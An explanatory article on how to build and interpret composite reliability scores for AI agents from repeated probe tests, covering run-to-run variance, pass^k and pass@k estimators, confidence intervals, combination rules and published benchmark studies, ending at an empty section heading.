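# Composite reliability scores for AI agents built from repeated probe tests

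## What is a probe test, and what should a reliability score say?

A composite reliability score for an AI agent summarizes in one number how often the agent succeeds on a fixed set of small tests that its operator repeats every day. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps, calling tools to act on its surroundings and using the results to decide what to do next. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into the language model and the harness, the software that runs this loop and manages what the model sees. A change to either can change the test results, so the score applies to the whole system.

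Each of the small tests is a probe: a fixed task with a defined starting state and a rule for marking the result. One attempt by the agent at one probe is a run, and the probes behind a score together form the suite. The pass rate of a probe is the share of its runs that succeed. If the operator adds new runs as they arrive and gives less credit to old ones, the composite becomes a running score. ("Probe" has an unrelated use in AI research, for a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) is about that kind.)

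### An example with four probes

Take an invented agent that answers the customers of an online shop. Its operator runs four probes, 20 times a day each.

| Probe | Task | Pass rate | Share of real work | Cost of one failure (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Order look-up | 0.98 | 70% | 1 |
| B | Refund within policy | 0.90 | 20% | 10 |
| C | Refusing a refund that policy forbids | 0.95 | 8% | 100 |
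| D | Recovery from a tool timeout | 0.70 | 2% | 5 |

Probe B starts from a test database with one order that qualifies for a refund, and the agent passes if the database shows that refund and no other change at the end. Probe C starts from an order outside the return period, and the agent passes if it issues no refund and tells the customer why. In probe D, the order tool fails to answer the first call, and the agent has to notice, try again and finish the job. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) is a real test set of this last kind. It injects timeouts and other tool faults from a fixed plan, so that every episode replays exactly.

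The pass rates in the table are the agent's true long-run rates. A real operator sees only failure counts, which average 0.4 a day on A, 2 on B, 1 on C and 6 on D. The fourth column is the usage profile, the share of real work that each kind of task makes up, and it differs greatly from the test schedule. Timeouts make up 2% of real work but a quarter of the test runs. The expensive mistake, paying a refund that policy forbids, concerns a task that makes up 8% of real work.

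### Why the same probe passes and then fails

An AI agent can get different results when it repeats the same task, which someone used to testing ordinary software would not expect. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations five times on each of 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, 18 to 46% of the tasks did not land in the same band (pass, partial or fail) on all five runs. Scores on a single task can vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Wiedmann and colleagues found that in 42% of their configurations, rerunning the identical set-up changed whether the agent finished.

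The most obvious cause is sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these into probabilities and draws from them:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how likely the model is to draw less probable tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case with four tokens in which the most likely token has a probability of 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.64 at 1 and 0.45 at 2. An unusual draw mostly changes the wording in a chatbot, but in an agent it can determine whether the next tool call looks up the order or hands the case to a human. The tool then returns something different, the model reads that in its next step, and the two runs may never converge again.

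Some randomness remains even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which a large Qwen model was sent the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". This happens because a server bundles requests from many customers into one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds up numbers. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits, which is enough to swap two tokens that are almost tied.

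The same researchers rewrote the low-level routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate speed test, against 26 with the standard ones. Some serving software has begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (November 2026) still describes variation at temperature zero as a fact of production systems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's answers.

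Setting the temperature to zero makes short answers much more consistent, but a study of coding agents found no such gain. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated prompts to the small model gpt-4o-mini and found that the number of distinct answers was about 24% of the number of runs at temperature zero and 99% at 0.7. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, which attempted the same 500 tasks ten times per configuration. The overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst pass, and the spread was no smaller at temperature zero for any of the six pairings of model and harness. A likely reason is that a long run has many points where two tokens are almost equally probable, and a different choice early on is enough to send the agent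 down another path. For one model, temperature zero also cut the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. An operator who sets the temperature to zero for the probes but leaves it higher for live customers may therefore be measuring an agent that behaves differently from the one in service.

Other causes are outside the model, such as changes to its tools. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026), altered tool interfaces caused 45 failures across 200 tasks, and an automatic repair step recovered 33 of them. Changes in the middle of a task are worse. In *SWE-Shift* (2026), a test of coding agents, all 17 systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored zero when a tool or session protocol changed after work had begun. The computer that hosts the test also matters. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage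 points on one coding benchmark between the set-ups with the most and the fewest computing resources.

An agent's score also depends on who plays the customer. A refund probe needs someone to ask for the refund, usually a second language model. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the simulated user, across seven models and 375 service tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 overall, and from 0.588 to 0.886 on the retail tasks. Each simulator attempted each task only once, so some of the gap is chance, but a difference of 30 points over 114 retail tasks is far too large to be all chance. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 real people play the customer and found that simulated customers were too cooperative, which raised the agent's success rate above what it achieved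 with humans.

Sampling and rounding scatter the results around a stable pass rate, and averaging over more runs reduces that scatter. A new tool version or a new simulator changes the pass rate itself, which more runs can't correct. The operator has to keep those parts of the test fixed, or at least record when they changed.

### Four things people call reliability

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) point out in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* that "reliability" has no standard definition and that its meaning varies by industry. For agents, the term is used in at least four senses, and a score that is adequate under one can be worthless under another.

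The simplest measure of reliability is the average success rate, the share of attempts that work. Flehmig and colleagues use it because there is no agreed alternative. Another measure is consistency, which means getting the same outcome each time, so an agent that fails a task on every attempt is perfectly consistent.

Engineers define reliability more strictly, as the chance that a system works without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated period. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence, and that average benchmark accuracy does not measure reliability. Their definition of failure covers unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results, so an agent that reaches the right refund through an unauthorised action has failed. A longer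 period can sharply reduce the chance of working without failure. Probe A's pass rate is 0.98, but if failures are independent, the chance of getting through 100 look-ups in a row without one is 0.98^100, or about 13%.

In psychology, reliability is a property of the test and not of the person who takes it. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things measured, with the rest being noise. Sediqin and colleagues apply the idea to agent tasks with the ratio

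ρ = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

in which the "between" variance comes from differences among tasks and the "within" variance from repeated runs of the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses a related coefficient, the intraclass correlation. A high value means that a repeat of the test would give much the same picture. It leaves open whether the test measures the right thing, which is the question of validity.

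A composite score built from pass rates can estimate only the agent's average success on the tasks in the suite, under test conditions, over the recent past. Weighting the probes only changes which average it estimates. To estimate reliability in the engineering sense, an operator would also need to know how many tasks the agent will face in the period and whether its failures are independent or clustered, and would need some evidence that real customers resemble the probes. Reliability in the psychologist's sense is a property of the score, not the agent, and the score must have it before anyone relies on it.

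### Two agents at 80%

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent X always passes 80 of them and always fails the other 20. Agent Y has an 80% chance of passing any task on any attempt. In a single run, X scores 80 and Y scores about 80, so you can't distinguish the agents by their totals.

Over five runs of the test, X passes the same 80 tasks every time. Y, which has a 0.8 chance of passing each task, passes only about 33 tasks on all five attempts (0.8^5 = 0.328, a measure called pass^k) and almost never fails a task on all five. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is a task's pass rate, which gives X a 1 and Y a 0.36. The psychologists' ratio gives X a 1 and Y a 0, because Y's tasks all have the same pass rate. That zero does not measure Y's quality. The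 ratio would be undefined even for an agent that passed everything, since it would have no variance of either kind.

Once the shop knows which 20 tasks X fails, it can send them to a person and let X handle the rest unattended. Retrying those 20 tasks with X is pointless. A retry raises Y's success rate from 80% to 96%, provided somebody notices that the first attempt failed, but no task is safe to leave to Y unattended. Which agent is better depends on whether failures are easy to spot, which the 80% score doesn't measure.

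An easy safeguard is to report each probe's pass rate next to the composite. Running the same fixed task twenty times a day will soon show whether its pass rate is near 0 or 1, like those of X's tasks, or in between. Probe D's rate is in between, at 0.70, which means the agent can recover from a timeout but often doesn't.

### Who would use a running score

One use of a reliability score is deciding whether to release a new version of an agent. In *New Paper*, an essay for a general audience, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that companies should consider requiring a reliability threshold before an agent moves from the sandbox to real customers, much as aviation requires certification before service. They also distinguish agents that work unattended from tools whose output a person reviews, and accept lower reliability from the reviewed tools. This distinction matters when deciding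 how much an agent may do alone. The shop might let its agent answer order questions freely but still want a human to approve refunds, because at a pass rate of 0.95 the agent pays out 100 units on one in twenty forbidden requests. That decision rests on probe C alone, since the composite would obscure that probe's pass rate.

To choose between two suppliers' agents, a buyer needs both tested on the same suite, with the same simulated customers and computing resources. Differences in computing resources alone have produced gaps of 6 points, so scores that two suppliers measured separately are weak evidence of which agent is better.

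Changes in the score matter more than its level when it is used to raise an alarm. Flehmig and colleagues see monitoring as support for a human operator, who decides whether to step in and switch to a fallback. A score that is always 5 points too high can still be used for an alarm, because a constant error doesn't affect changes in the score. If the same score were compared with a release threshold, the extra 5 points would let through an agent that should have failed.

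## How do repeated runs of one probe become a number?

Suppose an agent passes probe D, which tests recovery from a tool timeout, in 14 of 20 runs on a Monday. The natural estimate of the pass rate is c/n, where c is the number of passes and n is the number of runs, which gives 0.70. In this example, the true pass rate p is also 0.70, but the same agent could easily pass 11 or 17 runs on Tuesday. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate, is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.10 for this probe. The formula assumes that all 20 runs have the same chance of passing and that no run affects another.

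### A range for the pass rate

The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives 0.50 to 0.90 for 14 passes in 20 runs. It works badly for probes that the agent nearly always passes. After 18 passes in 20, the upper end is 1.03, which is impossible for a pass rate. After 20 passes in 20, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only the value 1. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that a standard error of zero does not establish that the true pass rate is 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this kind of error bar for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points, and a probe run 20 times a day takes 15 days to reach 300.

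The Wilson interval is the usual repair. It takes each possible pass rate in turn, works out the standard error as if that rate were the true one, and keeps the rate if the observed result lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two ends gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with p̂ = c/n and z = 1.96

A Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same result. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the operator believed about the pass rate before the runs, and updates it with the results. If the prior is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, the updated distribution (the posterior) after c passes in n runs is Beta(a + c, b + n − c). The prior Beta(1, 1) makes every pass rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Monday's 14 passes and 6 failures update it to Beta(15, 7), which has a mean of 15/22, or about 0.68.

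| Passes in 20 runs | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Mean of Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 18 | 0.77 to 1.03 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 19 | 0.85 to 1.05 | 0.76 to 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.95 |

The middle 95% of the Beta posterior matches the Wilson interval to two decimals in every row, so the choice between them hardly matters for one day of one probe. The posterior is more convenient when the operator wants to use the pass rate in further calculations or has earlier evidence to put into the prior. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to partial credit and recommends adding runs until the interval is as narrow as the decision requires. The paper tests the method on simulations and competition mathematics, not on agents.

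A day of 20 straight passes, as in the last row of the table, is common and gives only weak evidence about rare failures. Probe A has such a day two days in three (0.98^20 = 0.67), and even probe B, which fails one run in ten, has one about every eight days (0.90^20 = 0.12). If the true failure rate is f, the chance of 20 straight passes is (1 − f)^20. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after such a day is still about 14%. (The table's lower limit of 0.84 corresponds to 16% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end.)

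### Every time, or at least once

A pass rate is the chance that a single run of a task succeeds. For k separate runs of the same task, pass^k is the chance that all of them succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If the runs are independent and the pass rate p is known, pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At k = 1, both equal the pass rate. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that many papers report only pass@1, and too often from a single run.

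Pass@k is the older of the two and comes from code generation, where a programmer can test several candidate programs and keep one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, calls tools and has to follow a written policy. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. On the retail tasks, the agent built on gpt-4o succeeded on more than 60% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Some of the benchmark's airline tasks later proved faulty. For example, some had past dates that made the requested action impossible, so any agent would score zero on them at every k. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out the faulty airline tasks.

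*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) lists the same measure under the names Pass-hat@k and G-Pass@k, and describes a threshold version that requires at least a given share of the k runs to succeed.

The true p is unknown, so both measures have to come from the counts. The standard estimators are

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only passes. Take 8 passes in 10 runs and k = 4. There are 210 groups of four, and 70 of them contain no failure, so pass^4 is 70/210 = 0.333. Raising the observed pass rate to the fourth power gives 0.8^4 = 0.410 instead. (Pass@4 comes out at exactly 1, since two failures can't fill a group of four.)

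The estimate of 0.333 is preferable because raising the observed pass rate to the fourth power gives too high a result on average. The result of 0.410 would be right if the true pass rate were 0.8, but 8 passes in 10 don't establish that. Suppose an agent's true rate is 0.8 and the ten-run test is repeated many times. The number of passes varies, and because the fourth power rises ever more steeply, tests with more passes than expected raise the average more than tests with fewer lower it. The observed rate to the fourth power averages 0.469, well above the true 0.410, while C(c, 4)/C(10, 4) averages exactly 0.410. Milletarì and Kundu describe the same bias as drawing with replacement, because the simple power counts one lucky run several times, as if it were several fresh runs.

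Being right on average does not make the estimate precise. Milletarì and Kundu give its exact variance,

Σ_{r=1..k} [C(k, r) C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k))

where r is the number of runs that two randomly chosen groups have in common. For p = 0.8 and k = 4, the standard error is 0.28 with 10 runs, 0.19 with 20 and 0.08 with 100. A pass^4 from ten runs is close to worthless on its own.

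The pass^k estimate gets worse as k approaches n. *AgentWorld* (2026) calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% for an agent that passed 8 of 10 runs, and presents this as the chance that eight users in a row are well served. With n = 10 and k = 8, however, the estimator can only return 1, 0.2, 0.022 or 0, and an agent with a true pass rate of 0.8 would pass all eight attempts 17% of the time.

Another mistake is to count the checks within a run as separate runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) constructs an example with two coding agents that each submit one program. One program passes 4 of its 10 unit tests and the other passes 2 of 5. Putting those test counts into the formula gives a pass@5 of 0.976 and 1.000, although neither program works. In the shop's probe B, "the refund is there" and "nothing else changed" are two checks on a single run, so together they add 1 to n.

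### Calculate for each task, then average

With more than one task, computing pass^k for each task and then averaging gives a different result from pooling all the runs first. Suppose an agent passes half its tasks every time and the other half with probability 0.6, for an average pass rate of 0.8. The first half have a pass^4 of 1 and the second half 0.6^4 = 0.130, which averages to 0.565. Pooling the runs and then taking the fourth power gives 0.8^4 = 0.410, the figure for an agent that passes every task with probability 0.8. Agents X and Y from the previous section are the extreme case, with a pass^4 of 0.80 and 0.41. When tasks differ in pass rate, pooling always understates pass^k and overstates pass@k.

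In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts, and it passed 47.5% of tasks on all 20 attempts (its pass^20). If every task had a pass rate of 66.5%, its pass^20 would have been 0.03%, so its failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 57.4% of attempts, about 9 points less than Claude Opus 5, but its pass^20 was 17.6%, about 30 points lower.

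Those pass^20 figures are probably somewhat too high. When k equals n, the unbiased estimator gives a task zero after one failure, so Li and colleagues instead raised each task's observed pass rate to the 20th power. A task that passes 19 of 20 runs then contributes 0.36 rather than zero.

### What k should stand for

Many papers set k to 4, 8 or 10 without giving a reason. In real use, k should be the number of attempts that all have to succeed before somebody checks the work or the harm is done. If a supervisor at the shop reviews refunds in batches of ten, the relevant figure for probe B is pass^10 = 0.90^10 = 0.35, so about two batches in three will contain an error. If the shop handles 100 requests a day, the usage profile implies that 8 will ask for a forbidden refund, and the chance that the agent handles all 8 properly is 0.95^8 = 0.66. The steps inside a task don't count toward k,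 because the pass rate already covers them.

Pass@k is relevant where a failure is easy to notice and retrying takes little effort, as with looking up an order. For probe C, pass@4 is 0.99999, but this figure is useless to the shop because the agent pays out the money the first time it fails.

Both readings of k assume independent attempts, but attempts close together in time may share a condition such as a slow server. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) calculates the effect. Suppose probe D passes 90% of the time when the order tool is healthy and 50% when it is degraded, and each condition holds half the time. The average is still 0.70. Four runs under the same condition all succeed with probability (0.9^4 + 0.5^4)/2 = 0.36, against 0.24 for independent runs, and the chance of at least one success falls from 0.992 to 0.969. Because successes and failures bunch together, retrying immediately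 helps less than the formula predicts. The paper suggests treating a gap between the observed and independent figures as a warning sign.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, uses all of these measures, though it tests single answers rather than agents. Each of 18 models answered 544 elementary questions six times, with no tools and only one turn. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variants that change names, word order or layout but require the same skill.

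For each question, the researchers calculated pass^4 and pass@4 from the six runs with the estimators given above. A family's pass^4 is the product of its four questions' values, which is the chance that 16 runs, four on each question, are all correct. Its pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 is correct. A single wrong answer sharply lowers a family's pass^4. A question answered correctly in five of six runs has a pass^4 of 5/15, so a model with 23 correct answers out of 24 in a family gets a family pass^4 of 0.33.

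| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4, one question | Pass^4, one question | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% ± 4.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% ± 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% ± 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% ± 6.0 |

The main result is the gap between the last two columns, which ranges from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Kelly and colleagues attribute it to models using an ability inconsistently, which is only partly right. A family counts as solved at least once if the model gets any of its four questions right, so a model that never solves one variant can still get full marks on family pass@4. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the two single-question columns differ by only 0.4 points, so nearly all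 of its family gap comes from about eleven questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions with mixed results.

Family pass^4 requires 16 successes, so any kind of failure lowers it. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its runs, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its score by 4.4 points.

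The intervals for family pass^4 come from a bootstrap, which draws 136 families at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. It draws whole families because the four questions in each are related. The bootstrap fails for a model with 100% on family pass@4, since every redraw also gives 100%, so the researchers used a Wilson interval there. For 136 out of 136, it runs from 97.3% to 100%. The order at the top is uncertain because the intervals overlap. GPT-6.2 Sol, in second place, scored 86.9% ± 5.2, and Gemini 4 Neon, in third, scored 85.8% ± 5.8.

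The choice of questions limits what the percentages mean. The researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and kept a variant only if at least one of a panel of seven models had failed it. A family pass^4 of 92.4% would therefore presumably be higher on ordinary simple questions. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished. But newer models still share weaknesses with older ones. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 failed the same variant. The selection may also have affected the ranking, since the panel contained three Gemini models, three Claude models and only one from OpenAI, whose models take five of the top eight places. Operators who build probes from past incidents will have the same problem. Such probes are good for checking that old faults stay fixed,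 but their pass rate doesn't measure how often the agent succeeds at normal work.

The researchers required that at least three of four people solve each seed. All four solved 86 of the 136 seeds (63%), so one person failed on each of the other 50, even though the questions were considered "easy for humans". The best model had a 97.5% chance of answering one question correctly four times in a row. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the human figure comes from four different people rather than one person repeating a task.

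Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the other variants in its family. In 61 to 85% of the families where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it failed only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six runs. This benchmark can't show whether agents behave similarly, but if they do, running probe B 20 times a day in one wording gives a precise pass rate for that wording and leaves other wordings largely untested.

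### Why an agent passes only some of the time

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing, using tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. Over ten runs of each task, one agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but succeeded every time on only about 36%. To find out why, the researchers changed one condition at a time and compared repeated runs of the same tasks before and after each change, mostly with three runs per setting.

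They used two paired tests, which compare each task with itself so that differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that went from being solved on every run to not, or the reverse. If G tasks are gained and L are lost, the statistic is (G − L)²/(G + L), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For example, if 30 tasks became reliable and 10 stopped being reliable, the statistic would be 400/40 = 10. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the number of successes on each task, so it also counts smaller changes, such as a task improving from one success in three runs to two.

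Randomness in the model does not fully explain why an agent's results vary between runs. The researchers removed that randomness by setting the temperature to zero and using serving software whose output doesn't depend on the batch. Pass^3, the rate at which an agent succeeds on all three of three runs, rose from 0.125 to 0.180 and from 0.152 to 0.205 for two smaller agents, but fell from 0.222 to 0.166 for an agent built on a Qwen model. For all three agents, pass^3 was still lower than the success rate on a single run.

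The table gives pass^3 for three stronger agents under the other changes.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 0.454 | 0.612 | 0.357 |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 0.416 | 0.557 | 0.355 |
| Clearer instructions | 0.576 | 0.673 | 0.382 |
| Up to five retries, no specific feedback | 0.557 | 0.668 | 0.496 |
| Up to five retries with specific feedback | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.634 |
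| Clearer instructions and a plan refined twice from earlier runs | 0.651 | 0.662 | 0.424 |

Vague instructions were a major source of inconsistency. Rewriting the tasks to spell out what counted as success gave the GPT-5 agent a net gain of 48 reliably solved tasks and Claude a net gain of 22. Kimi's net gain of 9 was not significant on McNemar's test, although its successes per task did rise significantly. The rewriting drew on the marking script, so the agents were told exactly what the script checked, and a real customer's clarification would probably help less. A real customer's feedback would probably also help less than the feedback in the retry condition, which a second model wrote with access to the evaluation result. Each run in the retry rows can also include several attempts, so those rows are not comparable with single-attempt pass^3.

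Plans based on earlier runs helped GPT-5 and, less clearly, Kimi. Claude got worse after the first round, losing 15 more tasks than it gained, and had mostly recovered after the second. The study made about two dozen comparisons and applied two tests to each, so a couple of significant results could be due to chance. That is a reason to trust the effect of clear instructions on GPT-5 more than the smaller effects of the plans.

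For the shop, the result on instructions matters most when a probe's pass rate is in the middle. Probe C, for example, requires the agent to give a reason for refusing. If the agent's instructions don't mention this, some runs will fail for omitting the reason, and the operator will record a gap in the instructions as unreliability.

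## How can different probes be combined into one score?

The shop's agent passes 98% of its runs on probe A, 90% on B, 95% on C and 70% on D. To combine these pass rates into one score, the operator has to decide how much a good result on one probe can make up for a bad result on another. The common rules differ widely on this, even when they weight every probe equally.

### Five rules of combination

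Suppose the shop is considering two other agents. Agent V passes 99% of its runs on probes A, B and D but only 60% on probe C, which tests whether an agent refuses forbidden refunds. Agent W passes 88% on every probe.

| Rule | V | W | Can a good result make up for a bad one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.893 | 0.880 | Yes, point for point |
| Geometric mean | 0.874 | 0.880 | Partly |
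| All four probes must pass | 0.582 | 0.600 | Not within a round |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.88 | No |
| Gate of 0.80 on C, then arithmetic mean | Rejected | 0.880 | Only if the agent meets the gate |

The arithmetic mean of the four pass rates equals the chance that a run succeeds if the operator picks a probe at random. V leads W by 11 points on each of the other three probes and trails by 28 points on C, so V has the higher mean and would keep it until its pass rate on C fell below 0.55. Choosing V on this basis would be a bad decision for a shop that loses 100 units on every forbidden refund.

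The geometric mean multiplies the four pass rates and takes the fourth root. It depends on proportional changes rather than point changes, so if one pass rate halves, another has to double to make up for it, and a zero on any probe makes the whole score zero. W now ranks first by a small margin, and V would lead again if its pass rate on C rose from 0.60 to 0.62. The geometric mean sharply lowers the score of an agent that almost never passes one of the probes, but when all the pass rates are fairly high, it gives nearly the same score as the arithmetic mean. For the shop's present agent, the geometric mean is 0.875 and the arithmetic mean is 0.883.

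Under an all-or-nothing rule, the operator runs each probe once and counts the round as a success only if all four pass. If failures are independent, the chance of success is the product of the four pass rates. This product ranks agents in the same order as the geometric mean, which is its fourth root. *Humanity's First Exam* applies the rule within each family of four related questions and then averages over families, so a solved family can make up for a failed one. The rule suits probes that are versions of one job. It is harder to justify for order look-ups and timeouts, because a customer tracking a parcel is unaffected when another customer's refund fails. The score also falls as the suite grows. An agent that passes every probe 98% of the time gets 0.92 with four probes and 0.67 with twenty.

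The minimum depends only on the worst probe, so high pass rates on other probes can't make up for V's 0.60. However, the probe with the lowest pass rate may not test the most serious problem. The minimum for the shop's current agent is its 0.70 on probe D, although the timeouts that D tests are rare in real work and cost little. The operator could halve forbidden refunds without changing the score.

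A gate sets a minimum for chosen probes, and the operator averages the results only if the agent meets it. A gate of 0.80 on C rejects V and leaves W with 0.880. A gate of 0.90 rejects both, whereas the other rules always produce a winner. Once an agent passes the gate, good results can again make up for bad ones. The weakness of a gate is that a small change in results can decide whether an agent passes. With a gate of 0.90 on C and 20 runs a day, the shop's present agent, whose true rate is 0.95, would miss it about one day in 13, and an agent with a true rate of 0.85 would meet it two days in five. A gate therefore needs more than one day's runs.

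### The Princeton reliability score

All of the shop's probes produce pass rates, so their average is also a pass rate. But many published composites mix different kinds of measurement. For example, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University combined measures of how consistent, robust and predictable an agent is, but reported its safety separately.

The researchers tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and work with files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported that setting. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with injected tool faults, and with changed data formats and tool interfaces. After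 each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p̂ − 1)², averaged over tasks | 1/9 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the divergence between two runs' action frequencies | 1/18 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the edit distance between two runs, divided by the longer run's length | 1/18 |
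| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average relative spread in cost, time and so on | 1/9 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 | 1/9 |
| Robustness | Changed formats | The same ratio | 1/9 |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions | The same ratio | 1/9 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)² | 1/3 |
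| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate | None |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | None |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule broken | None |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where the agent broke a rule | None |

Two runs can use the same actions in a different sequence. For example, an agent might look up a purchase, pay the refund and then message the customer on Monday, but send the message before the refund on Tuesday. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. The edit distance is two changes in three steps, so the sequence scores 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. For resource use, a standard deviation of 20% of the average gives a score of exp(−0.2) = 0.82.

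The dimension scores and the overall score are

consistency = (outcome + average of the two action measures + resources) / 3

robustness = (faults + formats + rewording) / 3

predictability = Brier score

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

overall = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

Eight of the twelve measures enter the overall score, and the Brier score makes up a third of it. The overall score leaves out calibration and discrimination because the Brier score already reflects both. Rabanser and colleagues offer the equal weights as a default and suggest that users change them, or drop a measure, to fit the application. A brainstorming tool, for example, should not lose points for taking a different route each time.

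The researchers exclude safety from the overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always at the maximum severity of 1. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If safety were one of four equal parts of the overall score, these violations would lower the total by only 0.0025. The researchers instead make it a hard constraint that safety must not get worse, which amounts to a gate. The language model GPT-4o judged which actions broke the rules, so the safety figures depend on its accuracy.

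### What the Princeton study found

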